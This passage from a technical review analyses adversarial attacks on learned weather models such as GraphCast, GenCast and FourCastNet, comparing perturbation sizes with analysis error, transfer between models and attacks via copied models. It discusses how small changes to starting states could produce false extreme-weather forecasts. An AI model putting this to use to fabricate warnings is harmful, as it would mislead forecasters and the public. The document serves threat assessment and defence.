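Vonich and Hakim's gradient shows which changes bring the forecast closer to one known outcome. Meteorologists often ask a more general question: which change of a given size grows the most? For a small change d, the forecast changes by roughly J d, where J is the table of sensitivities (the Jacobian) for the whole rollout. The leading singular vector is the d that maximises

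size(J d) / size(d).

The second singular vector maximises the same ratio among all changes at right angles to the first, and so on.

The two-variable toy model used earlier to explain gradients also illustrates singular vectors. In one step, the new temperature is t + w and the new wind is 0.5t + w. The leading singular vector has a temperature component of 0.62 and a wind component of 0.79, and the step stretches it to 1.78 times its length. The perpendicular change, with components of 0.79 and −0.62, shrinks to 0.28 times its length. The main difference from a targeted attack is that this calculation doesn't use a desired forecast.

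Lorenz introduced singular vectors to forecasting, and forecasters later used them to generate ensembles, according to *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability with transition to turbulence* (2014). They rely on the approximation J d, which fails for large changes or long forecasts. A conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation avoids it by using the full model f. It is the solution of

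maximise size( f(x + d) − f(x) ) over d, subject to size(d) ≤ e.

Some untargeted adversarial attacks search for the change to the starting state that moves the forecast as far as possible. Climate researchers were already solving this problem with simple ocean and atmosphere models before anyone attacked a learned weather model.

For a small neural network, software can compute J directly and extract its singular vectors with a standard routine. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) does this, then combines the leading vectors with random weights, adding each combination to one forecast and subtracting it from another. For one-degree GraphCast, J would have about 58 trillion entries, too many to store.

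An Arnoldi iteration avoids storing J by running the model on a few perturbed states, using the results to choose new perturbations, and repeating. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) applies this method to a learned model started from an ICON analysis for 15 January 2025. It searches for perturbations that grow over 24 hours, using 12 loops with blocks of eight perturbations. The method needs no gradients, and if each loop runs the model once per perturbation, the search takes 96 forecasts.

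### Cyclone Xynthia in a learned and a physics-based model

Some small disturbances grow fast in the real atmosphere, so fast growth in a learned model is not a fault in itself. A more useful test is whether the model is sensitive in the same places as a physics-based one. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010.

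Their learned model was SFNO, the network design behind the second version of FourCastNet. They computed how changes to the starting state would affect the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. An earlier study had made the same calculation with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model.

The two sets of maps look very similar. Both models were most sensitive to a thin filament of moisture within a long band of humid air that stretched from the Azores towards Portugal. In both, a stronger moisture contrast across the band led to stronger winds over the Bay of Biscay. SFNO's patterns were coarser and had lower peaks, despite its finer grid. As the lead time increased from 24 to 48 hours, the sensitive area in SFNO moved west, as it should, because the weather was coming from that direction.

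SFNO was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere. The team knows of no physical explanation for this and suspects that the network learned a spurious relationship in training. An attacker could exploit either kind of sensitivity, but a perturbation that relied on the spurious one would be unlikely to affect a physics-based model.

The comparison has no numerical score because the two models used different starting data, grids and variables. SFNO's training data also included Xynthia, but the storm made up only about 0.01% of the samples. Baño-Medina and colleagues argue that this was too little for the network to have memorised it.

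They then scaled the sensitivity pattern to the size of a realistic starting error and ran the model twice, adding the pattern to the starting state in one run and subtracting it in the other. After 36 hours the kinetic energy near the storm had risen by 15 to 50 m²/s² in the first run and fallen by almost as much in the second, so the response was still close to linear. The storm's unperturbed kinetic energy was just over 200 m²/s², so this amounts to a change in wind speed of roughly 2 m/s.

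The GenCast attack raised the wind far more than the Xynthia experiment did, with a perturbation well below the typical starting error. This is possibly because it recalculated the gradient in every round, while the Xynthia experiment followed a single gradient, but the two also differed in model, target area and lead time. Applying both methods to one model would show which of these differences matters most.

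The adjoint of a physics-based model rests on a linear approximation that usually fails after a few days, so learned models' gradients are harder to check at longer lead times. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) computes gradients for Hurricane Ian at lead times from 6 to 12 days. The forecast error became more sensitive to the starting winds as the lead time increased, and the gradient implied that moving the subtropical jet stream slightly south would improve the forecast. This is physically plausible, but no adjoint calculation can confirm it at such lead times.

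### Better analysis, or model faults that cancel

An optimised starting state can improve a forecast either by removing an error from the analysis or by adding one that offsets a fault in the model. For example, if GraphCast moved storms eastwards too slowly, starting a storm too far east would make its later position more accurate but the analysis less accurate.

Testing the optimised states in a second model can help tell these cases apart, because a real correction should help any good model. In the heatwave study, GraphCast's optimised states improved Pangu-Weather's ten-day forecasts by a similar amount, and Vonich and Hakim concluded that model error played little part. The larger sample did not support this conclusion. At day 4, when Pangu-Weather benefited most, Vonich and Hakim found that the optimised states reduced squared error by an average of 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in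 Pangu-Weather, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse.

Part of the shortfall has technical causes. Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two input states that the search adjusts, and it does not use vertical wind. The states also had to be interpolated from a one-degree grid to a quarter-degree grid.

Another part of the difference in improvement could arise even if both models responded to the change in the same way. The search moves GraphCast's forecast in the direction that removes GraphCast's error, and Pangu-Weather's error is different. Suppose the two models' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.47. A change that shifts both forecasts identically and removes 62% of GraphCast's squared error would then remove only 21% of Pangu-Weather's. The published figures measure how much Pangu-Weather's forecast improved, but assessing how well a perturbation transfers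 would also require knowing how far the forecast moved and in which direction.

Vonich and Hakim argue against the suspicion that their optimised states are adversarial examples on the grounds that an attack maximises a loss, while their search minimises one. This distinction holds only for untargeted attacks. A targeted attack also minimises a loss, and their search differs from it only in using the true weather as the target. They also report that every search levelled off at a similar error, even with ten times as many rounds. This shows that the optimiser is reliable, but not whether the states it finds are adversarial examples.

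Their better argument is that the forecast has to match 56 successive states, which leaves much less freedom than matching a single final state would. One-degree GraphCast has 10.8 million adjustable input values, about 4% of the number of values in a 14-day target. But successive weather maps resemble one another, so the target contains far less independent information than that percentage suggests.

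They repeated the search for 12 dates using NASA's MERRA-2 archive instead of ERA5 and found equal or slightly larger reductions, so the search does not depend on the archive GraphCast was trained on. A sharper test would be to compare the optimised ERA5 and MERRA-2 states for the same date. If both searches remove real errors, these states should be closer together than the original analyses.

### Adjusting the model instead of the starting state

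Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then tested the two explanations directly. They left the ERA5 starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast's weights until the forecast matched the weather that followed. To limit the adjustment, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. A 512 by 512 matrix has 262,144 entries, but a rank-2 adjustment has only 2,048 adjustable numbers. The whole network had about 180,000 adjustable numbers, equal to 0.5% of the number of weights in GraphCast.

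Over 36 starting dates in 2017, changing only the starting state lowered the ten-day loss by 79%, compared with 76% for changing only the weights and 80% for changing both. A large improvement in the forecast is therefore not enough to tell whether the error came from the starting state or the model. With a separate weight adjustment for each forecast day, the reduction reached 87%, which Vonich and Hakim consider a possible sign of overfitting to a particular stretch of weather.

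They next used Pangu-Weather as a check during the search. In each round, they used GraphCast's gradients to propose a change to the starting state and a change to the weights. They kept the change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. If it helped GraphCast alone, they kept the change to the weights instead. During the first 200 rounds, 17% of the proposals led to a change in the starting state and 45% to a change in the weights. The rest brought no improvement.

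The table shows how much the resulting starting states reduced each model's error in 500 hPa height over days 1 to 10. Each model used its original weights, and the errors are not squared.

| How the search chose the starting state | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly with the weights, similar penalties on both | 29% | 8% |
| Jointly with the weights, strong penalty on weight changes | 75% | 13% |
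| Without the Pangu-Weather check | 79% | 14% |
| With the Pangu-Weather check | 31% | 21% |

From the first row to the second, the improvement in GraphCast more than doubles while the improvement in Pangu-Weather rises by five percentage points, so most of the extra improvement is specific to GraphCast. With the check, the two models' improvements are much closer, and Pangu-Weather improves more than in any other row. Vonich and Hakim also found that a search without the check can eventually make Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse while GraphCast's keep improving.

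These results suggest that both explanations apply, with compensation for GraphCast's own faults the larger part. The 31% is only a rough estimate of the share due to analysis error, because changes that compensate for faults common to both models can pass the check, and real corrections can fail it if they don't improve Pangu-Weather's forecast of 500 hPa height. On half of the dates, stopping the unchecked search early helped Pangu-Weather more than the check did. Vonich and Hakim call for comparing the optimised states with observations that ERA5 did not use, which would be more conclusive.

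Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, ran eight learned models from Vonich and Hakim's optimised state for the heatwave. They also ran them from the starting state of a member of a large physics-based ensemble that had forecast the heatwave correctly 12 days ahead. In both cases, accuracy varied widely between models. In a further 1,000 forecasts with NeuralGCM, several different starting states led to an accurate result. The researchers think such states may work because errors cancel, rather than because the states are closer to the truth. Their conference abstract gives no scores for individual models, so it doesn't show which ones benefited.

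The doubt extends to the claim of 30-day predictability. In the study of 2020, Vonich and Hakim took the long forecasts as a sign that the real atmosphere is predictable for at least that long at large scales. In the later study they are less sure, because they can't tell where a meaningful fit ends and overfitting begins. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that in their simplified Lorenz 96 system, errors grew about eight times more slowly in a network trained only on the slow variables than in the true system. This is another reason for caution, because a model in which errors grow too slowly may be able to follow the real weather for longer than a perfect model could.

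### What a successful optimisation implies for an attacker

Whichever explanation is right, a change of a few tenths of a degree and a few tenths of a metre per second was enough to move GraphCast's ten-day forecast most of the way to a chosen sequence of weather. An attacker able to subtract the same change from the optimised state would restore the ERA5 state and its ordinary forecast, which has much larger errors.

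However, the resulting error would be no larger than that of an ordinary ten-day forecast. The true weather is also an easy target in one respect, because small errors in the starting state could plausibly produce it. A storm that appears in no ensemble member may be much harder to produce.

*Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) examines the same heatwave, but searches for changes to NeuralGCM's starting state that make the heat worse. The optimised forecasts were 3.7 °C hotter than the extreme temperatures in an ordinary 75-member NeuralGCM ensemble. The purpose was to study how bad such an event could have been, but the calculation is the same as the one for creating a false heat warning. NeuralGCM is a hybrid model, so forecasts can evidently be steered this way even when the model is not entirely a neural network.

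If optimising the starting state mostly corrects analysis errors, a perturbation that changes one model's forecast should also affect other models, including physics-based ones. If the optimisation mostly exploits faults in one model, an attacker has to know which model the forecasters use, and running a second model would offer some protection. The evidence from GraphCast and Pangu-Weather lies between these cases.

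### Which pairs of models have been tested

The attacks on FourCastNet, GenCast and GraphCast described above were all evaluated on the same model that supplied the gradients, so the direct evidence on whether perturbations transfer to other models comes from starting states optimised to improve forecasts. "None known" in the table means that these studies report no result, though one may exist elsewhere.

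| Source of the starting state | Receiving model | Aim | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, 2021 heatwave | Pangu-Weather | Improve | Similar gain at ten days | Vonich and Hakim |
| GraphCast, 732 starts | Pangu-Weather | Improve | 21% less squared error at day 4, against 62% in GraphCast | Vonich and Hakim |
| GraphCast, checked with Pangu-Weather, 36 starts | Pangu-Weather | Improve | 21% less error over ten days, against 31% in GraphCast | Vonich and Hakim |
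| GraphCast, 2021 heatwave | AIFS, GenCast, NeuralGCM, FuXi, Pangu-Weather, both FourCastNets | Improve | Large spread in accuracy | Miyawaki and colleagues |
| Physics-based ensemble member, 2021 heatwave | The same seven and GraphCast | Improve | Large spread in accuracy | Miyawaki and colleagues |
| SFNO and COAMPS, Xynthia | Each model's own perturbation only | Change wind | Similar sensitivities, no exchange | Baño-Medina and colleagues |
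| FourCastNet, GenCast or GraphCast | Another learned model | Attack | None known | – |
| GraphCast | A fine-tuned version such as NOAA's AIGFS | Attack | None known | – |
| Any learned model | A physics-based model | Improve or attack | None known | – |

The results for improved forecasts don't show how well attacks transfer to other models. A change that improves one model's forecast may correct a real error in the starting state, which would help any good model. An attack contains no such correction, so it might transfer less well. But an attacker can choose a target that exploits a sensitivity many models share, such as sensitivity to the moisture contrast that fed Xynthia.

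The largest gap is the lack of tests in physics-based models. Vonich and Hakim suggest running their optimised states in a conventional model but leave this to future work. COAMPS and SFNO responded to similar patterns, so it is plausible that perturbations optimised for one would have some effect in the other, at least for a 36-hour forecast of a mid-latitude storm. Swapping the perturbations between the two models would test this. The result matters for the hybrid systems in the United States and Canada.

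### Attacks without the model's weights

An attacker without gradients could try changes to the starting state and use the resulting forecasts to work out which ones help. Imgrund and colleagues consider this impractical for weather models because a typical attack would need about 1,000 queries, which would take about 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours. They suggest that an attacker might use a copied model instead.

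The argument is sound for someone who sees only the official forecasts, and it even understates the difficulty. Each forecast starts from different weather, so the result of Monday's trial would be little help in predicting which change would work on Friday. Running the model every six hours would cut the wait to 250 days, but each run would still start from different weather. Each of the 1,000 queries would also require altering the official starting state, and the forecasters could notice any of these changes.

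The time limit does not apply if the attacker can run the model privately. At less than a minute per ten-day forecast, 1,000 queries take less than 17 hours. An attacker with a private copy can usually compute gradients too, but not always. Vonich and Hakim used Pangu-Weather only as a check because its official release produces forecasts but cannot compute gradients automatically.

An attacker may need more than 1,000 queries to estimate the gradient well. If the attacker tests k random directions in a state with n values, the best estimate has a cosine similarity of only about √(k/n) with the true gradient. For one-degree GraphCast, with 10.8 million input values, 1,000 queries give about 1%. If the attacker tries only smooth patterns, with perhaps 40,000 independent values, this rises to 16%. Deng and colleagues' failed random search against the cyclone-tracking program is consistent with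 these estimates. An Arnoldi iteration can find growing patterns with fewer runs, but it doesn't select them for their effect on a particular storm.

A copied model would let the attacker do most of the work offline. It could be a public model from which the operational one was developed, as GraphCast is for AIGFS, or a new network trained to reproduce the centre's published forecasts from its published analyses. The closest precedent is Deng and colleagues' imitation of the cyclone-tracking program. A forecast model is much harder to imitate, since a copy can match the original's typical forecasts and still respond differently to an unusual perturbation.

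Vonich and Hakim's weight adjustments illustrate this difference. The starting states that passed the Pangu-Weather check cut the error by 31% in the original GraphCast and by 75% in the adjusted version. The adjustment involved only 0.5% as many numbers as the model has weights. On the unmodified ERA5 states, it improved the first day's forecast by 7% and made the fifth day's 9% worse. Two closely related models can respond very differently to the same change. However, the search had fitted the adjustment and the starting state to each other, so ordinary fine-tuning may alter the response less.

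An attacker could also combine the two approaches by taking gradients from the copy and using a few queries to check which changes work on the real model. The search with the Pangu-Weather check already does this, with GraphCast as the copy. It made 400 proposals for each date and raised the improvement in Pangu-Weather from 14% to 21%. Checking that many proposals against official forecasts at 12-hour intervals would take up to 200 days, so this method too depends on private access to the receiving model.

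Imgrund and colleagues' argument thus rules out learning an attack from the official forecasts alone, but the threat from copied models remains untested. NOAA could test the most relevant case by computing perturbations on the public GraphCast and feeding them to AIGFS. Measuring how far they move the AIGFS forecast towards the attacker's target over many dates, compared with matched random noise, would show how much protection the fine-tuning provides.

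## How small the perturbations are, measured against analysis error

The published studies report perturbation sizes in units that can't be compared directly. The measure is a percentage increase in noise for GenCast, a ratio to random noise for FourCastNet, and a cap in standard deviations for GraphCast. In kelvins, the typical changes differ by a factor of more than 200. The GenCast attack probably changes temperatures by about a tenth of the analysis error, while the FourCastNet attack changes them by around ten times that error.

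### Choosing a common scale

Temperature is the best variable for comparison because every attack on a starting state can alter it. "Typical change" below means the root-mean-square change over the values the attack altered, unless otherwise noted.

As a rule of thumb, analysis error is 0.5 to 1 K in the middle of the troposphere. It is often larger near the ground, perhaps 1 to 2 K over land, where hills, coasts and cold valleys make temperatures vary within a grid cell. These figures are rough, but the differences between the experiments are mostly large enough that this doesn't matter.

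Multiplying a change in standardised units by the variable's standard deviation converts it to kelvins. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025), which introduces another attack on learned weather models, gives a standard deviation of 21.05 K for ERA5 temperature 2 metres above the ground. Most of that variation comes from the contrast between the tropics and the poles and from the seasons, so it reveals little about how uncertain the temperature is at a given place and time. A change of 0.1 standardised units is 2.1 K, which is more than the usual analysis error.

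### The two readings of the GenCast budget

The largest budget that Imgrund and colleagues allow is 0.25%, but their wording supports two readings of what it measures. When they describe the set-up, they limit the increase in total noise to 0.25%, which allows a perturbation of about 7% of the background error. They apply the 0.25% to the perturbation itself when they describe the attacks on real storms, and that would make the perturbation 28 times smaller.

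Two details favour 7%. Ueyama and colleagues report a value of 0.07 from the original code. The researchers also add the variance of the attacker's noise to the variance of the natural noise, both in the paper and in Imgrund and colleagues' conference slides. This calculation turns an increase of 0.25% into a perturbation of 7%.

The claim that the perturbation budget is more conservative than an average satellite's 1% share of the observation error also fits the 7% figure. If the 1% is a share of the variance, a 7% perturbation adds about half as much, since 0.07² is about 0.005. A 0.25% perturbation would add only about 0.0006%, which is 1,600 times less than the satellite's share and would hardly be comparable to tampering with one satellite.

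The strongest evidence comes from a statistical test that Imgrund and colleagues used to see whether the added noise could be detected. The test estimates the variance of the errors in a state and checks whether it is higher than expected. With n independent values, the estimate has a relative sampling error of

√(2 / n).

A one-degree GenCast state has 65,160 × 84 values, or about 5.5 million, so the sampling error in the variance is about 0.06%. Increasing the noise by 0.25% raises the variance by 0.5%, eight times the sampling error. Adding a perturbation of 0.25% of the background error raises the variance by about a hundredth of the sampling error, which is too little to detect with any test of this kind.

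The budget is almost certainly 7% of the background error. If the smaller figure were right, the test would flag every attack within the budget at its false-alarm rate. But for temperature, it flagged the new attack about 3% of the time and DP-Attacker, an older method, about 46% of the time, although both reached the extreme threshold within the budget on average. Some individual attacks needed more than the budget, but many would have had to exceed it at least tenfold to explain the 46% rate.

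There is some doubt about the unit of the 0.07 budget. The researchers report converting it to physical values using the background error of each variable. If the code instead applied 0.07 to GenCast's ordinary standardised inputs, the temperature near the ground would change by about 1.5 K, close to the full analysis error. Running the public code and printing the perturbation in kelvins would settle this.

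### GenCast's background error in kelvins

Imgrund and colleagues estimated the background error from GenCast's own 12-hour forecasts. ERA5's background comes from a physics-based model, so they measured the error of a different forecast from the one ERA5 uses.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. In a well-calibrated ensemble, a single forecast has an error about 1.4 times that of the ensemble average, which would make the budget too large. But the forecast also starts from ERA5 and is then compared with ERA5, so an error present in both states cancels, which would make the budget too small. For example, if ERA5 is 1 K too warm over a desert all week and GenCast keeps it too warm, the comparison won't reveal that error.

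With a background error of 1 K, the full budget allows a typical change of 0.07 K. The smaller budgets that were enough to produce an extreme forecast of wind or heat allow about 0.04 K. For wind, with a background error of 2 m/s, the full budget allows a typical change of 0.14 m/s. Even if these estimates were wrong by a factor of two, the typical change would be well below analysis error.

That holds for the global average. The perturbation budget uses one value per variable for the whole planet, but analyses are more accurate over Europe and North America than over the Southern Ocean. Where the local error is a third of the average, a change of 0.07 K is about 20% of the local error.

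### Whether the attack changes 0.1% of the measurements

According to the abstract and introduction, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. The paper also describes the attacker as able to modify only a small fraction of the values at each grid point. A reader could reasonably conclude that more than 99.9% of the input is unchanged.

The algorithm updates every value in both input states and has no rule limiting the changes to 0.1% of the values at each grid point. Each grid point has only 84 values per state, so 0.1% of them would be less than one value. The 0.1% figure matches the results only if it is read as the increase in noise, rounded up, since wind and temperature needed about 0.08%.

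The difference matters because a sparse perturbation of the same overall size would be much easier to see. Suppose the attacker changed temperature at only 0.1% of the grid points, about 65 of them, and kept the same standard deviation over the whole grid. A typical change of 4% of the background error would become

0.04 / √0.001 ≈ 1.3 background errors

at each altered point. The attack stays small because it spreads the change over millions of values.

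### FourCastNet and the ratio to random noise

Arif and colleagues report ratios that compare the WAAPO perturbation with noise in all 20 variables worldwide. Multiplying each ratio by the noise level of 0.3 and by the square root of the value in the third column below gives the typical change in the values the attack altered.

| Attack | Reported ratio | Values in the noise / values altered | Typical change, standardised units | Typical change in temperature |
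|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 0.565 | 20 | 0.76 | 16 K |
| South American patch | 0.105 | 346 | 0.59 | 12 K |

The second row assumes that the patch attack alters only temperature 2 metres above the ground (2-metre temperature), because the paper describes the experiment as a local temperature perturbation. The paper also names 2-metre temperature as the variable it alters when it restricts the attack to specific variables. If the code instead altered all 20 variables inside the patch, the typical change would be 0.13 standardised units, or 2.8 K for 2-metre temperature, which is still more than the analysis error.

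Both attacks therefore exceed the analysis error and the several kelvin of spread in a ten-day ensemble. In the Amazon, where temperatures at a given hour vary by only a few kelvin from day to day, a change of 12 K would stand out on a map.

### FABLE and the trouble with averages

FABLE is a targeted attack designed to change the forecast in one place but not elsewhere. It splits the input into coarse and fine patterns and puts most of the change into the fine ones. In the global experiment, Deng and colleagues retrained FourCastNet to forecast a single variable on a grid with cells 5.625 degrees wide, about 600 km at the equator. The model takes 12 six-hourly maps and predicts the next 12. The attacker picks a random cell and tries to make its temperature forecast 9 to 10 K warmer or colder, with smaller changes in the eight cells around it.

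The paper reports an average change of 0.0087 standardised units, which is 0.18 K. It defines this measure as a sum of absolute changes, but the reported values fit only an average. The fast gradient sign method changes every value by the same amount, so a sum would be larger on a larger grid, but the paper reports exactly 0.1000 for this method on two grids of different sizes.

An average of 0.18 K sounds harmless, but any single value could change by up to 2.5 standardised units, or 53 K. The input has 12 maps of 2,048 cells, which makes 24,576 values, so the total change is

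0.0087 × 24,576 ≈ 214 standardised units.

Very different perturbations have this total:

- Every value changes by 0.18 K.
- One value in ten changes by 1.8 K, and the rest stay the same.
- The nine target cells change by 42 K in all 12 maps, and the rest of the world stays the same.

The last of these would amount to writing a false heatwave into the input and letting the model continue it. FABLE probably did something less crude, but the average cannot rule it out. The root-mean-square change is more informative because it gives large changes more weight. For a given average and cap, it can be no larger than

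√(average × cap) = √(0.0087 × 2.5) ≈ 0.15 standardised units,

or 3.1 K. FABLE's typical change therefore lies somewhere between 0.18 and 3.1 K. The largest change and the 99th percentile would narrow this down, and both are easy to compute.

Each value on the coarse grid is an average over a region hundreds of kilometres wide, so local analysis errors partly cancel. If a cell contained four areas with independent errors of equal size, the error in its average would be half that of each area. A change of 0.18 K is therefore a larger share of the relevant error than it would be of the error at a single point.

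FABLE changed the input less than ALA, the next best method by average change, which altered it by 0.44 K on average. But ALA missed the target by only about a fifth as much as FABLE did. Comparing two attacks by size alone is fair only if both get equally close to their target.

Deng and colleagues also attacked a regional model of North America, but that result is hard to convert to physical units because the standard deviation they list for its temperature data, 38.33 K, is too high. Half the values lie between 275 and 293 K and all lie between 232 and 315 K, so the standard deviation cannot be much above 30 K.

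### The experiments side by side

The table adds three earlier experiments for comparison: the noise test by Pathak and colleagues, the attack on GraphCast's starting state using Cyc-Attack, and Vonich and Hakim's search for starting states that improve the forecast. A dash means there is no figure to convert.

| Experiment | Height | Typical change | Largest change allowed at one point | Typical change / analysis error |
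|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast attack, full budget | All levels | 0.07 K | 18 K | About 0.1 |
| GraphCast, improved forecasts | 1.5 km | 0.33 K | No limit | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| FABLE, retrained FourCastNet | 2 m | 0.18 to 3.1 K | 53 K | 0.1 to 3 |
| Random noise, FourCastNet | 2 m | 6.3 K | No limit | 3 to 6 |
| WAAPO, South American patch | 2 m | 12 K | No limit | 6 to 12 |
| WAAPO, worldwide | 2 m | 16 K | No limit | 8 to 16 |
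| Cyc-Attack, GraphCast's starting state | A few km | – | Over 30 K | – |

The GenCast row assumes a background error of 1 K. Its 18 K figure is the extreme case in which the attacker concentrates the entire allowed temperature perturbation at one of the 65,160 grid points, since 0.07 × √65,160 is about 18. A limit on the root-mean-square change is stricter than a limit on the average, but both allow large local changes.

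Only the perturbations in the GenCast attack and the search for better forecasts are clearly smaller than analysis error. WAAPO's are far larger, FABLE's could be larger or smaller, and Cyc-Attack allowed perturbations that were far larger. So of the attacks, only the one on GenCast provides good evidence that an error too small to notice in the analysis can produce a false extreme forecast.

### How much GenCast has to amplify the perturbation

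At full budget, the GenCast attack raised the forecast temperature at the target by an average of 24.6 K after two days. This peak change is about 350 times the typical size of the initial change, 0.07 K. An amplification of 350 would be far beyond anything known from physics-based models, but the attacker can also concentrate the initial change. If it lies within 1% of the grid, it can be 0.7 K there, which reduces the ratio to 35.

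A fair comparison uses the same global average at both times. The initial root-mean-square change is 0.07 K by definition. The final one depends on how far the false warmth extends, which the paper doesn't report, so it has to be estimated. Suppose the warming is A at the target and falls off with distance r as exp(−r² / 2s²). Its root-mean-square over the whole Earth, whose radius is R, is then about

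A × s / (2R).

For A = 24.6 K and s = 500 km, this gives 0.97 K, so the change has grown about 14-fold.

| Width of the warm area, s | Global change after two days | Growth if the perturbation is 7% of background error | Growth if it is 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 km | 0.48 K | 7 | 190 |
| 500 km | 0.97 K | 14 | 390 |
| 1,000 km | 1.9 K | 28 | 770 |

Ordinary errors grow much more slowly. In Selz and Craig's experiment with the physics-based model ICON, wind differences from realistic noise grew about 1.7-fold in two days. Vonich and Hakim's adjustments to GraphCast's starting state led to forecast changes roughly ten times as large as the adjustments, but over ten days.

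The better comparison is with the leading singular vector, the pattern that grows fastest. In physics-based models, it typically grows 10- to 30-fold in amplitude over two days. The figure depends on the model's resolution, whether the model includes the heat released by condensation, and how the calculation weights wind against temperature. Studies often report growth in energy, which is the square of the growth in amplitude.

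With a budget of 7%, GenCast's amplification falls in roughly the same range. Growth of several hundredfold would be far outside that range, which is another reason to doubt the smaller figure. It is a weak reason, because a neural network could have sensitivities that the atmosphere lacks.

Although the overall growth matches, GenCast may not respond as the atmosphere would. The leading singular vector is the fastest-growing pattern anywhere on Earth that day, and it usually lies in the mid-latitude storm tracks. Imgrund and colleagues chose their cities and dates at random and still reached 24.6 K on average. They also needed less noise near the equator, where large-scale errors usually grow more slowly. At many of these places, GenCast probably amplified the perturbation more than a physics-based model would.

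The estimate is too rough to prove this. It assumes a shape for the warm area, covers only one variable, and takes the background error to be 1 K. A background error of 0.5 K would double the estimated growth. Measuring the growth directly would require only the perturbed and unperturbed forecasts, run with the same random noise. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over the globe would give the true growth for every variable, which could be compared with the growth of the leading singular vector for the same date.

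## Whether the perturbations and forecasts obey atmospheric physics

The GenCast attack changes each variable by only about 7% of the background error, but even a change that small can be unlike any real error. If an analysis places a low-pressure system too far west, its pressure, wind and temperature are all wrong, but they remain consistent with one another under the laws of motion. An attack that adjusts each variable separately can break this consistency. A physics-based model would probably damp much of the resulting perturbation. A learned model has no equations that enforce consistency, so researchers have to test how it responds.

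### Wind, pressure and temperature change together

Away from the ground and the equator, the pressure force on moving air nearly cancels the Coriolis force from the Earth's rotation. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. It ties the wind to the slope of a pressure level:

eastward wind = −(g / f) × (rise in height per metre northwards), where f = 2Ω sin(latitude).

Here g is gravity and Ω is the Earth's rotation rate. At 45°N, f is about 0.000103 per second.

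Suppose a perturbation raises the 500 hPa level by 10 m at one place in the northern hemisphere and leaves it unchanged 500 km to the north. At 45°N, the eastward wind between the two places should then increase by

(9.81 / 0.000103) × (10 / 500,000) ≈ 1.9 m/s.

If the same 10 m height drop occurred over 100 km, the wind should change by 9.5 m/s. Height changes over short distances therefore require strong winds nearby.

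Hydrostatic balance, in which the upward pressure force supports the weight of the air, links temperature to the height of pressure levels. Air expands as it warms, so the layer between 1000 and 500 hPa thickens by about 20 m for each kelvin of warming. If the 1000 hPa level stays fixed, raising the 500 hPa level by 10 m requires warming the layer by about 0.5 K. A balanced perturbation would therefore combine the 10 m rise with 0.5 K of warming and a 1.9 m/s change in wind.

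Real analyses follow these rules closely. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) shows that the wind calculated from the heights closely matches the actual wind in ERA5 at 500 hPa over the northern mid-latitudes. Near the equator, f approaches zero and the relation fails, so it can't be used to test perturbations in the region where GenCast was easiest to attack.

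None of the attacks enforces physical balance between variables. Imgrund and colleagues limit the mean and standard deviation of each variable but include no term that links one variable to another. Arif and colleagues call their FourCastNet perturbations physically valid, but their attack on near-surface temperature left pressure and wind unchanged. If the lowest kilometre of air warms by 12 K and the air above stays where it is, surface pressure should fall by about 4 hPa.

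In the GraphCast attack on Hurricane Irene, Deng and colleagues found that pressure and height changed less than wind, and more smoothly. Strong local winds need steep local pressure slopes, so this suggests the perturbation is out of balance. Confirming that would take a formula that includes the centrifugal force, which matters in a hurricane's tightly curved winds.

### How well ordinary forecasts keep the balance

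Learned models don't obey these relations perfectly even without an attack. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ERA5 and with ECMWF's physics-based model. The part of Pangu-Weather's wind that departs from geostrophic balance was too weak, and weakened further during the forecast. Rising air and rain depend on this part of the wind. Vertical motion over the oceans was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts at a similar resolution. These averages cover only a few days in September 2023.

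More recent results differ between models. In *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), GraphCast and Pangu-Weather stay close to the reference data in geostrophic balance, while FuXi's wind and height fields become less consistent with each other over time. NeuralGCM is closer to geostrophic balance than ERA5, which isn't necessarily an improvement, because real wind departs from balance wherever weather systems develop.

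Scores also depend on how much the researcher smooths the fields first. Geostrophic wind depends on the height slope between neighbouring points, so at 45°N a 1 m height error between points 28 km apart produces a false wind of 3.4 m/s. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) reports this kind of noise in several learned forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which disappeared after smoothing to a resolution of about one degree. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) also finds that smoothing brings a learned model's output closer to balance. Researchers checking an attacked forecast should therefore smooth it and the unperturbed forecast in the same way before comparing them.

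Checking the whole starting state would miss a small perturbation. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) measures imbalance as

√( mean |v − v_g|² / mean |v|² ),

where v is the wind and v_g the geostrophic wind. Take a state with winds of 20 m/s, of which 4 m/s is out of balance, so that the ratio is 0.2. Adding 0.14 m/s of unrelated, entirely unbalanced wind, roughly the GenCast attack's full budget, raises the ratio to 0.2001. A researcher can avoid this problem by subtracting the original state and testing the perturbation alone. Forecasters can't, because they don't have an unaltered copy.

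### Power spectra and the cause of blurring

Errors also have a typical distribution over scales. A power spectrum shows this distribution by splitting a map into waves of different lengths and adding up the squared amplitudes at each length. At wavenumber k, about k waves fit around the globe, so wavenumber 100 corresponds to a wavelength of roughly 400 km.

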